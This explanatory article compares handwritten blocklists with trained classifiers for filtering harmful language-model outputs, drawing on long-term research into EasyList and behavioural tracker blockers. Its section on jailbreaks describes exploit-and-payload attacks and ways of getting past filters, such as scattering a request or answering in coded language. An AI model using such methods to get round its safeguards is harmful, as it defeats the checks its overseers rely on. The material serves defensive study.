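# Rule lists and learned classifiers for blocking harmful AI outputs, with the evidence from tracker blocking

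## What is the difference between a blocklist and a filter that learns?

A content filter is a program that checks items on their way to a person or a machine and stops some of them. Email services use filters to block spam, and browser extensions use them to block ads. Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use filters to stop answers that could help someone build a weapon or commit a crime. Every filter needs a way to determine which items to stop.

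One way to block harmful AI outputs is a blocklist, a maintained set of explicit rules that each name something to block, such as an address, a word or a text pattern. Another is a classifier, a trained model that scores each item and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. Developers of web privacy tools have faced a similar choice for about two decades. Their tools block trackers, which are code or servers that record a person's activity across websites. Most of these tools depend on blocklists that people maintain by hand, usually called filter lists. EasyList, the most popular list for blocking advertising, dates from 2005. A few tools instead infer tracking from what a server does. Filters for language models are much newer, so the evidence from tracker blocking is a useful comparison.

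### A rule, a score and a test of behaviour

To load a web page, a browser usually sends separate requests for images, scripts and advertisements, often to other companies. A blocking rule stops a request before the requested content loads. *How to write filters*, a guide for users of the Adblock Plus browser extension, gives `||example.com^` as the most common form of rule. The two bars tie the rule to the start of a domain name, and the caret stands for a separator, such as a slash or a colon, or for the end of the address. The rule blocks example.com and all its subdomains but not example.com.ar, because a dot does not count as a separator. It does not depend on what the server sends, so it blocks harmless pictures as well as tracking scripts from the listed domain.

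But addresses change, so a rule that names the file banner123.gif misses the same advertisement when it comes back as banner456.gif. The text pattern `/banner\d+/` covers both because it matches "banner" followed by one or more digits, and it still leaves "banners" alone. Looser patterns block more advertisements but also more legitimate content. In another example from Adblock Plus, the short rule `adv` blocks requests for advertising but also blocks a legitimate page at the address advice.html. Adding the exception rule `@@advice` unblocks that page, but it also lets through any advertisement with "advice" in its address.

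Text rules for language models work much the same way. According to Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*, customers enter each item as either an exact match or a regular expression, the formal name for patterns like the banner one. If a company listed the name of an unreleased product, the blocklist would catch any answer containing that name but miss an answer that described the product without naming it.

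A classifier learns from examples instead of relying on such a list. Its developers collect examples, label them harmful or harmless, and run a training process that adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups. The model can then score text that wasn't in the examples. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. A higher score means greater confidence that the category applies. In OpenAI's own example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block it, while one set at 0.95 might not. A children's app would have good reason to set a lower threshold than a film archive. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

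Setting the threshold is thus a separate decision from training the filter. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) similarly distinguishes how well a detector ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones from how well it blocks and allows prompts under a limit on false alarms. Engineers can start with a limit and choose a threshold that meets it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two experimental filters at the AI company Anthropic so that each system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

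Behavioural detection means judging an item by what it does rather than by its name, address or wording. Privacy Badger, a browser extension from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, is the best-known example among tracker blockers. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it looks for techniques such as cookies (small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser) that carry a unique identifier. A cookie that records only that the user prefers French does not count, because it cannot single anyone out. Once Privacy Badger detects the same outside domain tracking on three separate sites, it blocks that domain, even if no one knew the domain's name in advance.

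### Jailbreaks and the place of an AI filter

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and some users look for prompts that get round this training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a malicious prompt into an exploit, which gets round the training, and a payload, which is the harmful request itself. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain. Defenders worry about this kind most because people can share it and reuse it with new payloads.

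The same division makes it possible to test for jailbreaks by behaviour. Piet and colleagues extract the exploit from a suspect prompt, add it to several other questions already known to be harmful, and check whether a language model answers them. Harmful answers are evidence that the jailbreak works, whatever its wording.

A filter sits outside the model, so an attacker has to get past both the model's own training and the filter, as Wang, Ji and colleagues note in *SoK* (2025), a survey of such defences. Many filters are guard models, which are classifiers, usually language models themselves, that screen another model's prompts, answers or both. A separate filter is also quicker to fix, because retraining a leading language model is slow and expensive. Piet and colleagues point out that developers can update a separate classifier far more often.

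A filter on the prompt acts before the model runs, so a blocked request uses no computing time on an answer, but the filter must predict harm without seeing what the model would have written. A filter on the answer checks the text that would reach the user, and can catch harm that was not evident from the prompt. However, chatbots normally display an answer while they are still producing it. OpenAI supplies its moderation scores for an answer only once the answer is complete, so an application that uses them to block answers must hold the text back until then. Answer filters can also mistakenly flag a refusal because it discusses the harmful request.

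Some attacks get past filters that check the prompt and the answer separately. The attacker may scatter a request through innocent-looking material, or have the model answer in coded language that makes sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a filter that repeatedly scores the prompt and answer together as the model writes. Testers who tried to break it found about half as many serious weaknesses per query as in a pair of separate filters, though the counts were small (2 against 13). The combined filter used about 50% more compute.

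### What "static or adaptive" runs together

A designer can choose separately who writes a filter's decision rule, what evidence the rule uses, and how often someone updates it. People often mix up these three choices when they describe blocklists as static and classifiers as adaptive.

One difference is whether people write the rule or training produces it. EasyList's maintainers write their rules. Privacy Badger's developers do too, since they say they define what tracking looks like and the program then finds the domains that fit on its own. Training produced the rule in OpenAI's moderation model, and no one can read it off as a list of conditions, though people still chose the categories and the examples.

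A blocking decision can be based on an item's identity, its content or its behaviour. A domain rule uses identity, a word list and a moderation model both use content, and Privacy Badger uses behaviour. The kind of evidence used often explains a failure better than whether a person wrote the rule or software learned it. The banner rule missed its target because the file had a new name. A trained model that scored only file names could have missed it too, while a handwritten test of behaviour could have caught it.

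How often a blocklist or classifier is updated depends on the organisation maintaining it as much as on the technology. Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018), in *Who Filters the Filters*, examined the public history of EasyList and found a median of 1.12 hours between changes. Microsoft warns customers that a new term can take about five minutes to join a blocklist. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated 2 June 2026, still describes the moderation model released twenty months earlier, in September 2024, and its test results date from that release. An unchanged classifier can still score new wording, so it doesn't go out of date in the way an unchanged list of addresses would, but it doesn't adapt until someone replaces it. Other classifiers are updated much more often. Piet and colleagues, for example, retrained theirs every week.

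In the survey by Wang and colleagues, a "static" defence inspects a prompt without altering it, and a "dynamic" defence rewrites the prompt to disarm it. The field's vocabulary is confusing here because these terms don't refer to whether a defence is updated.

### How rare harm makes most blocks wrong

Any filter, handwritten or trained, makes two kinds of error. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold for blocking catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones.

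A filter can have low false positive and false negative rates even though most of its blocks are mistakes. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful exchanges and 9,999,000 harmless ones. With a false negative rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter misses 50 harmful exchanges, blocks the other 950, and also blocks about 9,999 harmless ones. Of the 10,949 blocks, 950 are correct, which is under 9%.

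Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption changed | Harmful exchanges blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| The filter catches all harmful exchanges | 1,000 | 9,999 | 9.1% |
| The false positive rate falls to 0.01% | 950 | 1,000 | 48.7% |
| Only 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

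A tenfold cut in false positives changes the result far more than perfect detection, which barely affects it. Statisticians call overlooking this the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined the same problem in software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 came from real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that no one would bother to respond to them.

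How much this matters depends on what happens after a block. In the first row of the table, one in a thousand harmless exchanges is wrongly blocked. A company may accept that if the user only loses an answer, but it is much harder to accept if each block goes to a human reviewer or counts against the user's account. The true rate of harm is also uncertain. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI says that conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

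Filters in use can reach low flagging rates. The final system from Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. On 10 million exchanges a day, that would be 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, there would be 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, so at most a fifth of the 5,000 flags could be correct.

Many published tests reveal little about performance at such levels. AUROC, a common summary measure, captures how well a detector ranks harmful items above harmless ones across all thresholds. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) concludes that it does not indicate how much protection remains at the strict false positive rates that public services require. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports detection at a false positive rate of 1%, because a deployed filter meets far more harmless items than attacks. Even 1% would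 mean about 100,000 wrong blocks a day in the example above. Results also depend heavily on the choice of harmless test items. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested filters on innocent requests written in the style of jailbreaks, and every specialised jailbreak detector in the comparison wrongly flagged more than 25% of them on average. Few ordinary users write that way, so the figure does not predict everyday refusals, but it suggests that those detectors had learned to recognise the style of attacks more than their purpose.

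Rules run into the same trade-off. Axelsson observed that making a pattern more general, to catch more variations of an attack, raises the risk of false alarms, as happened with `adv` and the advice page. All these error rates also describe a filter's performance against the attacks of a particular time, and attackers look for new ones. The choice between a blocklist and a classifier therefore depends partly on which is better at catching harm when attacks no longer resemble those its makers knew, and on how much labour, data and computing each needs to keep working.

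## What does it take to keep a tracker blocklist working?

Rick Petnel started EasyList in spring 2005 and wanted it to be "simple, effective, easy to understand [and] easy to edit", according to EasyList's *About* page. In 2006 the project moved its rules against web bugs (small page elements that notify another company of a visit) into a separate list, now called EasyPrivacy. Petnel died in 2009 and other volunteers took over. In 2013 they merged EasyList with another popular list, Fanboy's List, whose author is still one of the editors.

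EasyList targets ads and EasyPrivacy targets trackers, though the two categories overlap because advertising companies also record what people view. The long-term studies of upkeep are about EasyList. Its editors have kept a public record of their changes since 2009, so researchers can measure how much work a large blocklist takes and how much of that work is useful.

### From a user's report to a new rule

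EasyList contains three kinds of rules. Network rules block requests, exception rules override network rules, and element rules hide parts of a page, such as empty advertising boxes. Snyder and colleagues counted 71,217 rules in February 2019, of which 47% were network rules, 9% were exception rules and 44% were element rules. Element rules don't improve privacy, because the browser still fetches the hidden item.

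Users report missed ads and broken pages on a forum, by email or on the code-hosting site GitHub. An editor looks at the page, writes or changes a rule, and saves the change to a public repository as a commit, a recorded edit that anyone can inspect. EasyList's editors prefer a plain report to a ready-made rule because they have to check the site anyway.

Blockers then download the new version on a schedule. Copies of the list at first expired after four days, so a mistake could stay on some devices for days after an editor had corrected it. Adblock Plus later shortened the expiry time to one day. *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 173 million active devices were using EasyList in January 2019.

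Very few people edit EasyList. When Snyder and colleagues studied it, more than 6,000 people had registered on its forum, but the five most active contributors had made 77% of the 93,858 commits. Alrizah and colleagues found 27 editors over nine years. EasyList's *Overview* now names four authors, known online as Fanboy, MonztA, Khrin and Yuki2718, who also maintain EasyPrivacy and several other lists.

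### Why two counts of the same work differ fourfold

Both research teams reconstructed about nine years of EasyList's history, and their totals are far apart:

| | Snyder and colleagues | Alrizah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | The list on one day with the list on the previous day | Each version with the version before it |
| Rules added | 124,615 | 534,020 |
| Rules removed | 52,146 | 448,479 |
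| Net growth | 72,469 | 85,541 |

If an editor adds a rule at noon and rewrites it at three o'clock, comparing the list from one day to the next shows one new rule, while comparing every version shows two additions and one removal. Snyder and colleagues used daily batches because their software overstated the number of changed rules when they compared single commits. Alrizah and colleagues instead reduced noise by discarding versions that only removed duplicates or rearranged the list, which cut the number of versions from 117,683 to 55,607.

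The daily count better reflects how the list changed, while the version count is probably closer to the amount of work editors did. Additions and removals together come to about 54 a day by the daily count and about 298 a day by the version count, so much of the editing revised rules that were already there or had just been added.

Rules that lasted past their first day often stayed on the list for a long time. Half of the rules that editors eventually removed had been there for more than 3.8 years. Snyder and colleagues took this as a sign that unused rules pile up, since editors added rules much faster than they removed them.

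The list has grown much more slowly since then. Böttger, Demir and colleagues counted 74,564 rules in EasyList in May 2024 (*Understanding Regional Filter Lists*, 2025). That is under 5% more than in February 2019. At the earlier pace, the list would have gained about 40,000 rules. The two teams may have counted slightly differently, but that wouldn't explain such a large gap. Editors must have been removing rules almost as fast as they added them.

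The work had not slowed down. Böttger and colleagues recorded 38,505 commits to EasyList in the year to April 2024, about 105 a day. That figure probably includes commits to EasyPrivacy and the Fanboy lists, which share EasyList's repository. A recent copy of the repository contains 284,517 commits in total.

### Broken pages go unnoticed for weeks

Alrizah and colleagues also collected 23,240 discussion topics from EasyList's forum. Nearly 18,000 were about ads that had got through, and 5,272 were about legitimate content that a rule had blocked. To find out how long wrongful blocks lasted, the researchers took old copies of the affected pages from the Internet Archive. They tested each page against the last version of EasyList before the fix, which let them identify the faulty rule and the date an editor had added it. They could reproduce 570 errors this way.

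More than half of the wrongful blocks lasted over a month before anyone reported them, and only about 15% were reported within a day. The longest delays were on sites with too few visitors to have a traffic ranking. These delays are a serious weakness in a system that depends on user reports. Users can easily see an ad that gets through, but they may not realise that a menu or a form is missing if they have never seen the page intact.

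Repairing errors took much less time than discovering them. Among 5,284 reports that the researchers could tie to a particular change in the list, editors took an average of 2.09 days to fix wrongful blocks and 6.05 days to fix missed ads. These averages cover only reports that editors acted on, and about 29% of the topics on missed ads got no reply. Many reports were no use to the editors. Of those they rejected, 63% lacked basic details, and about 8% came from people whose computers were infected with software that inserted ads.

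About two thirds of the wrongful blocks came from rules that were too broad when an editor added them. In the other third, a web designer gave a harmless part of a page a name that matched an existing rule. On the 500 most popular sites, designers caused more errors than editors did. An accurate rule can therefore start breaking pages years later, even if the list doesn't change.

Site owners sometimes find errors in a blocklist before its editors do. Digiday's *‘Just four dudes’* reports that visitors to Autotrader UK, an online car marketplace, complained that they could not see dealers' listings. Staff found that only people with ad blockers had the problem, and traced it to EasyList.

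Because the rules are public, the owner of a blocked site can point to the exact line that causes the trouble. EasyList asks owners to do this when they appeal, and to explain why the rule should be removed. The people who wrote the rule also judge the appeal. They say they will not remove a rule on a company's word, since its promises and policies can change, and that they ignore people who keep arguing after a decision.

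### How advertisers respond to a new rule

Public rules also help advertisers avoid being blocked. EasyList complains that some companies watch its commits and then switch domains or scripts to get around new rules. It classes these companies as abusive and blocks their new domains without warning. EasyList thanked the ad and tracking companies "that keep us busy" in a note marking 200,000 commits.

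To see how common this is, Snyder and colleagues visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018. Half were the 5,000 most popular sites in the Alexa ranking, and the researchers drew the other half at random from the rest of the top million. On each site their program opened the home page and up to three pages linked from it. It blocked nothing and recorded every request, and the researchers checked the requests against EasyList afterwards. When a file that a rule had matched turned up with identical content at an address that no longer matched, they counted an evasion:

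| Change | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New domain | 1,612 | cs03.etcodes.com became cs03.et-cod.com |
| Image size removed from the address | 176 | An address lost the label 160x600, a common banner size |
| File moved to the visited site's own domain | 84 | A file on cnn.com moved from turner.com to cdn.cnn.com |
| Advertising keyword removed | 73 | /images/ad/ became /images/gen/ |

New domains account for 83% of these cases, and two pairs of domains account for 684 of the 1,612. Some of the moves may have had ordinary technical reasons. The most common move, with 499 cases, was from a Google advertising domain to google.com. A blocker cannot block google.com because too much else depends on it. Moving a file to the visited site's own domain creates the same problem, and some trackers get a similar effect by using the domain name system to disguise their address.

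Despite these cases, the researchers found no general trend of evasion. If advertisers were routinely escaping new rules, the number of blocked requests would rise when a rule appeared and then fall back, which mostly did not happen. Snyder and colleagues suggest that constantly changing addresses is disruptive because it breaks sites that have the old address written into their pages and prevents browsers from reusing stored copies of files.

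Alrizah and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from ad servers' traffic. For each of 1,400 ad-server domains, they compared 30 traffic records from before the domain was added to EasyList with 30 from afterwards. Listing had a statistically significant effect on traffic for only about 60% of the domains.

The other 40% did not necessarily evade the list, because the traffic figures cover all visitors. Earlier research that Snyder and colleagues cite found that between 16% and 37% of internet users had an ad blocker, depending on the country, so even a rule that worked perfectly would remove only a minority of a server's visitors. Normal fluctuations in traffic could easily hide a loss of that size. A collapse in traffic can be equally misleading. In a larger set of about 6,900 domains, roughly half lost their traffic within three days of being listed. Most of those had joined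 the list almost as soon as they came into use, because certain ad networks generate random domain names and soon discard them. The rules worked, but the networks had probably already stopped using those domains.

Snyder and colleagues' method would miss much of this behaviour. It ignored files smaller than 50 kilobytes, which excludes most tracking pixels, and it could not identify a file whose content had changed along with its address. The search for a general trend relied on rules that editors added during the 74 days, and only 208 of those matched anything.

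The two results fit together if most advertisers do little about EasyList while a few work hard to escape it. Alrizah and colleagues' data support that explanation and show that a few companies can create a large share of the upkeep. Editors had added 8,541 domains belonging to one ad network, PopAds, since September 2016. About 88% of 311 websites that kept changing the labels on their ads were clients of another network, Yavli.

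*Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers* (Drazner, Jonker and colleagues, 2019) measured how well EasyList rules kept matching on the 5,000 most popular sites during 2017. For each rule and each site where it had matched at least once, the researchers checked every day whether it still matched. The share that did fell by about 0.13 percentage points a day, or roughly 10 points over 75 days, and then levelled off. Routine redesigns may have caused some of that decline. Nano Defender, a much less popular list aimed at scripts that detect ad blockers, showed no similar decline, which suggests that advertisers were reacting to EasyList in particular. But the comparison is weak, because the researchers had far less data for Nano Defender and its rules are more specialised.

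EasyList's editors run code that monitors certain websites for new ad servers, which lets them list some domains on the day they appear. When a site changed the labels on its ads, however, a replacement rule took 10.3 days on average. Existing types of rule could not block some tricks. Facebook scrambled the structure of its pages so that no stable label remained, and blocking its ads required a new type of rule based on what a page element contains. In 2015, users reported a trick in which clicking a link opens the page in a new tab while the old tab turns into an ad. Four years later, EasyList still had no way to block it.

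### Are most of the rules dead weight?

In the 74-day crawl, 90.16% of EasyList's network and exception rules never matched a request, and Snyder and colleagues called these unused rules "dead weight". Editors were adding about 30 rules a day, and 9.45% of the new rules matched a request, about the same share as for old rules. But the new rules that did match were used 0.65 times a day on average, compared with 6.14 for the old ones.

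A crawl is bound to overstate how many rules are unused. The program did not log in, shop or watch videos, and it never went more than one link from the home page. All its visits came from Amazon's servers in the eastern United States, which some sites block. The sample matters even more, because the researchers drew only 5,000 of the roughly 995,000 sites ranked below the top 5,000. A rule written for one of those less popular sites had about a 1 in 200 chance of being tested, so it could have worked for that site's visitors and still been counted as unused.

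A larger crawl weakens this defence. In 2024 Böttger and colleagues visited about 112,000 sites from nine places around the world, opening an average of 12 pages per site, and tested EasyList together with eight regional lists. About 93% of the rules matched nothing. If the earlier result were mainly due to the small sample, this crawl should have found many more rules in use, because it covered eleven times as many sites. However, it also drew its sites from each country's 10,000 most popular, so rules for obscure sites again had little chance to match.

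Some of the unused rules are certainly obsolete. A rule against a domain that PopAds used for a day and dropped will probably never match again. Alrizah and colleagues also found 104 duplicate domains from one ad network that stayed on the list for ten months. Neither crawl can show how many of the unused rules target abandoned domains and how many apply to rarely visited pages.

On a desktop computer, keeping all the rules adds little delay. Snyder and colleagues modified Adblock Plus to check each request against about 3,300 frequently used rules before sending it, then against the other 36,000 in the background. A rule that matched in the background joined the first group. They reported that this cut the delay from checking by 62.5%. But the median check only fell from 0.3 to 0.2 milliseconds, which saves less than a hundredth of a second on a site that makes about 75 requests. The background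 rules caught only 138 requests across the 10,000 sites, under half a percent of everything blocked. The test favored this design, though, because the researchers had picked the frequently used rules by crawling the same sites.

Old exception rules are more dangerous than old blocking rules. In 2010 an editor added an exception for the domain shackvideo.com to EasyList. The domain's registration lapsed in 2016 and someone else used it to deliver ads, which the exception allowed until an editor deleted it in January 2017. Another exception allowed any address that began with a certain site's name and ended in "adframe.js". It had no caret to mark the end of the domain name, so an advertiser could put the site's name at the front of a longer domain of its own. Editors added this exception in January 2014 and discovered the abuse in November 2016.

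The same measurements also show that the list's best rules last for years. A rule from September 2010 that blocks addresses containing ".com/ads/" matched 748,330 times in the 2018 crawl. In Böttger and colleagues' data, the top 100 rules accounted for 80% of the requests that any list matched, and the top 1,000 for 99%. Most web companies evidently still use predictable names and well-known domains for advertising, so a small set of old, general rules does most of the blocking. The rules added daily deal with the rest, with diminishing returns.

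Counting matches treats every block as equally valuable, which Snyder and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Blocking one malicious script may be worth more than blocking a thousand banner ads.

### Regional lists and the limits browsers set

EasyList mainly covers English-language and international sites, and other volunteers maintain lists for particular countries and languages. Böttger and colleagues compared eight of these with EasyList, after removing any rules copied from EasyList. Lists with more rules did not necessarily block more. The Japanese list had 5,633 rules of its own and matched 14.3% of requests on an average page, slightly more than EasyList at 13%. The Chinese list had 18,997 rules of its own but matched less than 1.3%. Only three lists performed best in the region they were written for.

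The researchers also found no correlation between how much a list blocked and how many people maintained it or how often they changed it. They concluded that a few carefully written rules may matter more than constant additions. But they compared so few lists that only a very strong correlation would have shown up, so this is weak evidence that upkeep makes no difference.

Another problem with treating the Japanese list as a model is that the study counted a request as tracking whenever a list matched it, so a list full of overly broad rules would score well. The researchers could not measure how many pages the rules would have broken, but they found at least one rule that was too broad. This rule, in the Chinese list, was apparently meant to block GIF images on two websites, but it matched requests to 17,275 different domains. They attributed this to a mistake in writing the rule. Such a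 mistake is easy to correct once someone notices it, because it is in one readable line, but the list's users had not got it fixed by the time the researchers found it.

People who need a regional list usually need EasyList as well, and some devices don't have room for both. On iPhones, a blocker gives its rules to the system, which does the matching itself so that a malicious extension never handles users' web traffic. In 2018 the system accepted at most 50,000 rules, Snyder and colleagues found, and EasyList alone took up about 40,000. The system also had to convert the rules into its own format after every update, which for 40,000 rules took 7.4 seconds on an iPhone X and 11.6 seconds on the older iPhone 6s. Converting 1,000 rules on the iPhone X took a quarter of a second.

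Google has since moved Chrome to a similar design, called Manifest V3, in which extensions declare their blocking rules in advance and the browser applies them. uBlock Origin, a popular blocker, was built for the older Manifest V2. Google planned to remove the last Manifest V2 extensions from the Chrome Web Store on 31 August 2026, according to the timetable quoted on uBlock Origin's project page. Microsoft scheduled the same change to begin for ordinary Edge users in August 2026. The uBlock Origin project now says the blocker works best on Firefox.

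Under this design, unused rules take up places that other rules could fill, which matters more than a delay of a fraction of a millisecond. The two-stage scheme that Snyder and colleagues tested would not work as built, because it relied on the extension running its own matching code on each request. Someone has to decide in advance which rules to leave out. The obvious candidates are rules that rarely match in a crawl of popular sites, but some of these work well for people who read smaller sites or browse in less common languages.

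## Do blockers that recognise tracking behaviour beat the lists?

A tracking company can register a new domain in minutes, but it still has to recognise people it has seen before. It usually does this by storing an identifier in the browser and sending it to a server. A blocker that detects those actions should keep working when the company changes its address to get past a list. Researchers have been building blockers that recognise trackers for over two decades, and many of these are trained classifiers. The best-tested design is hard to evade by changing address, but there is much less evidence that it blocks more accurately than the lists, because researchers nearly always use the lists to decide which of a classifier's answers are right.

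### Reading addresses, code and pictures

The first learned blockers examined one part of a web page at a time. Some scored requests using features such as the words in the address or the size of the reply. In *WebGraph*, Siby, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) point out that these classifiers inherited the weaknesses of the lists they imitated, so an advertiser could still avoid being blocked by removing a telltale word from an address.

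Other blockers examined JavaScript, the code that runs inside web pages. *AdGraph* (Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to get past them. Ordinary software tools can rewrite a script so that it looks different but does the same thing, which defeats a classifier that searches for telltale names. A classifier that monitors what each script does is harder to fool, but a tracker can have several scripts each collect a small, innocent-looking detail about the device, and a final script combine the details and send them off.

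A third approach examines how an ad looks on the screen, which seems a more dependable clue than its address because an ad has to look like an ad to viewers. Siby and colleagues consider appearance easy to manipulate too, and cite research on attacks that mislead image-based ad blockers. This approach is also of little use against trackers that have no visible part. A tracking pixel is a single dot, and a tracking script may display nothing.

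### How AdGraph classifies a request

Iqbal and colleagues tried to make evasion harder by combining addresses, code and page structure. Their program, AdGraph, represents each page as a graph, meaning a set of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). It works in four steps:

1. A modified version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, records the page as it loads. It notes every page element, script and request, and what caused each one.
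2. AdGraph builds the graph from this record. If a script inserts an image, for example, one edge runs from the script to the image element and another from the element to the requested file.
3. It then calculates 64 features. Content features describe an item on its own, such as the length of its address or whether it comes from an outside domain. Structural features describe its place in the graph, such as how well connected its neighbours are or whether a script inserted it.
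4. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees trained on different random samples of the data, votes on whether to block. AdGraph uses 100 trees, and they vote before the browser sends the request.

To train and test the AdGraph classifier, the researchers visited the home pages of the 10,000 most popular websites, of which 8,998 loaded. They labelled each of the 540,341 requested addresses as an ad or tracker if any of eight filter lists matched it. On pages held back from training, AdGraph's output matched those labels 95.33% of the time, but a program that blocked nothing would have scored about 81%, because the lists matched only 19% of the requests. AdGraph blocked 86.6% of the requests that the lists blocked, and 89.1% of the requests it blocked were on the lists. It did worst on scripts, blocking 8% of those that the lists allowed, compared with 0.4% of the images they allowed.

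Two reviewers also checked 110 popular sites for breakage, meaning harm that blocking does to a site's normal working. They tried each site with AdGraph and with Adblock Plus running the same eight lists. AdGraph stopped them from doing what they came to do on 5.9% of the sites, against 6.4% for the lists, a difference of only about half a site in this small sample. Minor problems were more common with AdGraph, at 6.8% against 3.6%. On this evidence, AdGraph is about as disruptive as the lists, and perhaps slightly more so.

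### Trackers that borrow the website's own name

Some trackers avoid domain rules by appearing to belong to the site a person is visiting. They do this through the domain name system, which converts names into the numerical addresses computers use. A CNAME record makes one name an alias for another. In an example from *A machine learning approach for detecting CNAME cloaking-based tracking on the Web* (Dao and Fukuda, 2020), example.com loads a script from a.example.com, and a CNAME record makes that name an alias for metric.tracker.com. The browser then connects to the tracking company but treats the request as part of example.com. The site's owner has to cooperate, but only by adding one record.

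One of a blocklist's main advantages is that a single rule can normally block a tracking domain on every website. With CNAME disguising, a list needs a separate entry for each website that uses the tracker, as Dimova, Acar and colleagues (2021) explain in *The CNAME of the Game*. The disguise also makes it harder for the tracking company to use its cookie to follow someone to another website, because the browser keeps that cookie with the visited site.

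In data from 4.2 million websites in October 2020, Dimova and colleagues searched for 13 companies that offered this kind of tracking. They found it on 9.98% of the 10,000 most popular sites, but on only 10,474 sites altogether, or about 1 in 400. Their own crawl gave a lower figure for popular sites, 5.47%, partly because it did not cover some popular subdomains. They regard their figures as lower bounds. The practice grew by 22% between 2018 and 2020.

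A blocker can look up the alias to see where it leads. This works if the alias leads to a known tracker, but some newer tracking sends the data to a server that the website's owner controls, which then passes it on. *Advances and Open Problems in Web Tracking* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this makes defences in the browser ineffective, because the data reaches the tracking company from another server. *SST-Guard* (2026) examined sites that run Google Analytics, Google's service for measuring visits, in this way. About 21% of the domains involved used a CNAME record, and the records led not to a known tracker but to general-purpose cloud services, which a blocker can't block entirely, just as it can't block google.com.

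### How a borrowed name defeats AdGraph

AdGraph uses much more than an address, so Siby and colleagues tested whether changing the address alone could make it misclassify trackers. They rebuilt it in Firefox and collected pages from 10,000 websites: the 1,000 most popular and 9,000 drawn at random from the next 99,000. The rebuilt classifier matched the lists 92.3% of the time. The researchers then changed the addresses of trackers that it had classified correctly, without retraining it.

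In the first test, trackers could change only their own domain names and the text after the question mark in an address, and AdGraph classified 8.7% of them as harmless. In the second test, trackers could also use a subdomain of the visited site, as in CNAME disguising, and AdGraph missed 96.6%. On about half of the pages, it missed every altered tracker.

The trackers had not changed their code or their place in the page, so AdGraph still had most of the information it needed to recognise them. But it relied heavily on the address. Its three most informative features were the length of the address, whether it belonged to a subdomain of the visited site, and whether it belonged to an outside domain. When a tracker borrows a name from the visited site, the last two are reversed. Training had given those features so much weight because they worked well on ordinary trackers, more than 90% of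 which came from outside domains in Iqbal and colleagues' data.

### Why WebGraph ignores addresses

Siby and colleagues therefore built a classifier, WebGraph, without content features. It keeps AdGraph's structural features and adds others that describe what an item does with stored information. They reasoned that a tracker can easily change its name but still has to store identifiers and share them with its partners.

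In the paper's example, a page loads a script from Tracker 1 and a frame (a page within the page) from Tracker 2. The script inserts an image from Tracker 2, and the browser's request for the image carries Tracker 2's cookie, which contains the identifier user1. Tracker 2's server redirects the browser to Tracker 1 and includes user1 in the new address. Tracker 1 sets its own cookie with the identifier userA and can now match the two identifiers to the same person. The frame also reads Tracker 2's cookie and sends it to Tracker 3.

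AdGraph represents this page as two unconnected groups of nodes because it records neither the cookies nor the redirect. WebGraph adds a node for each stored value, and edges for redirects and for requests that carry that value, so user1 links the two groups. It can also recognise an identifier in a few common encodings. From the graph it calculates features such as how often an item reads or writes cookies, how many redirects lead to it and how many earlier items share its identifiers. A trained classifier then scores the item, as in AdGraph.

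None of these actions is proof of tracking on its own. In the researchers' data, an ad or tracking resource received a cookie's value in an address 589,218 times, but harmless resources also did so 89,564 times. The classifier has to weigh many such signals together, and removing the address makes its job harder:

| Classifier | Agreement with the lists | Share of its blocks that the lists also block | Share of listed items it blocks | Evasion using the visited site's name |
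|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdGraph, rebuilt | 92.3% | 88.9% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| WebGraph with content features | 94.3% | 92.2% | 94.1% | Not reported |
| WebGraph without content features | 86.9% | 80.6% | 90.0% | 8.3% |

Dropping the content features more than doubled WebGraph's disagreements with the lists, from 5.7% of items to 13.1%, so Siby and colleagues are generous in describing its accuracy as comparable to AdGraph's. The lists would have allowed nearly one in five of the items WebGraph blocked. But dropping those features also cut the success rate of the strongest address attack from nearly 97% to about 8%. Some attacks still worked because trackers often pass identifiers inside addresses, so altering an address can hide some of the sharing that WebGraph looks for.

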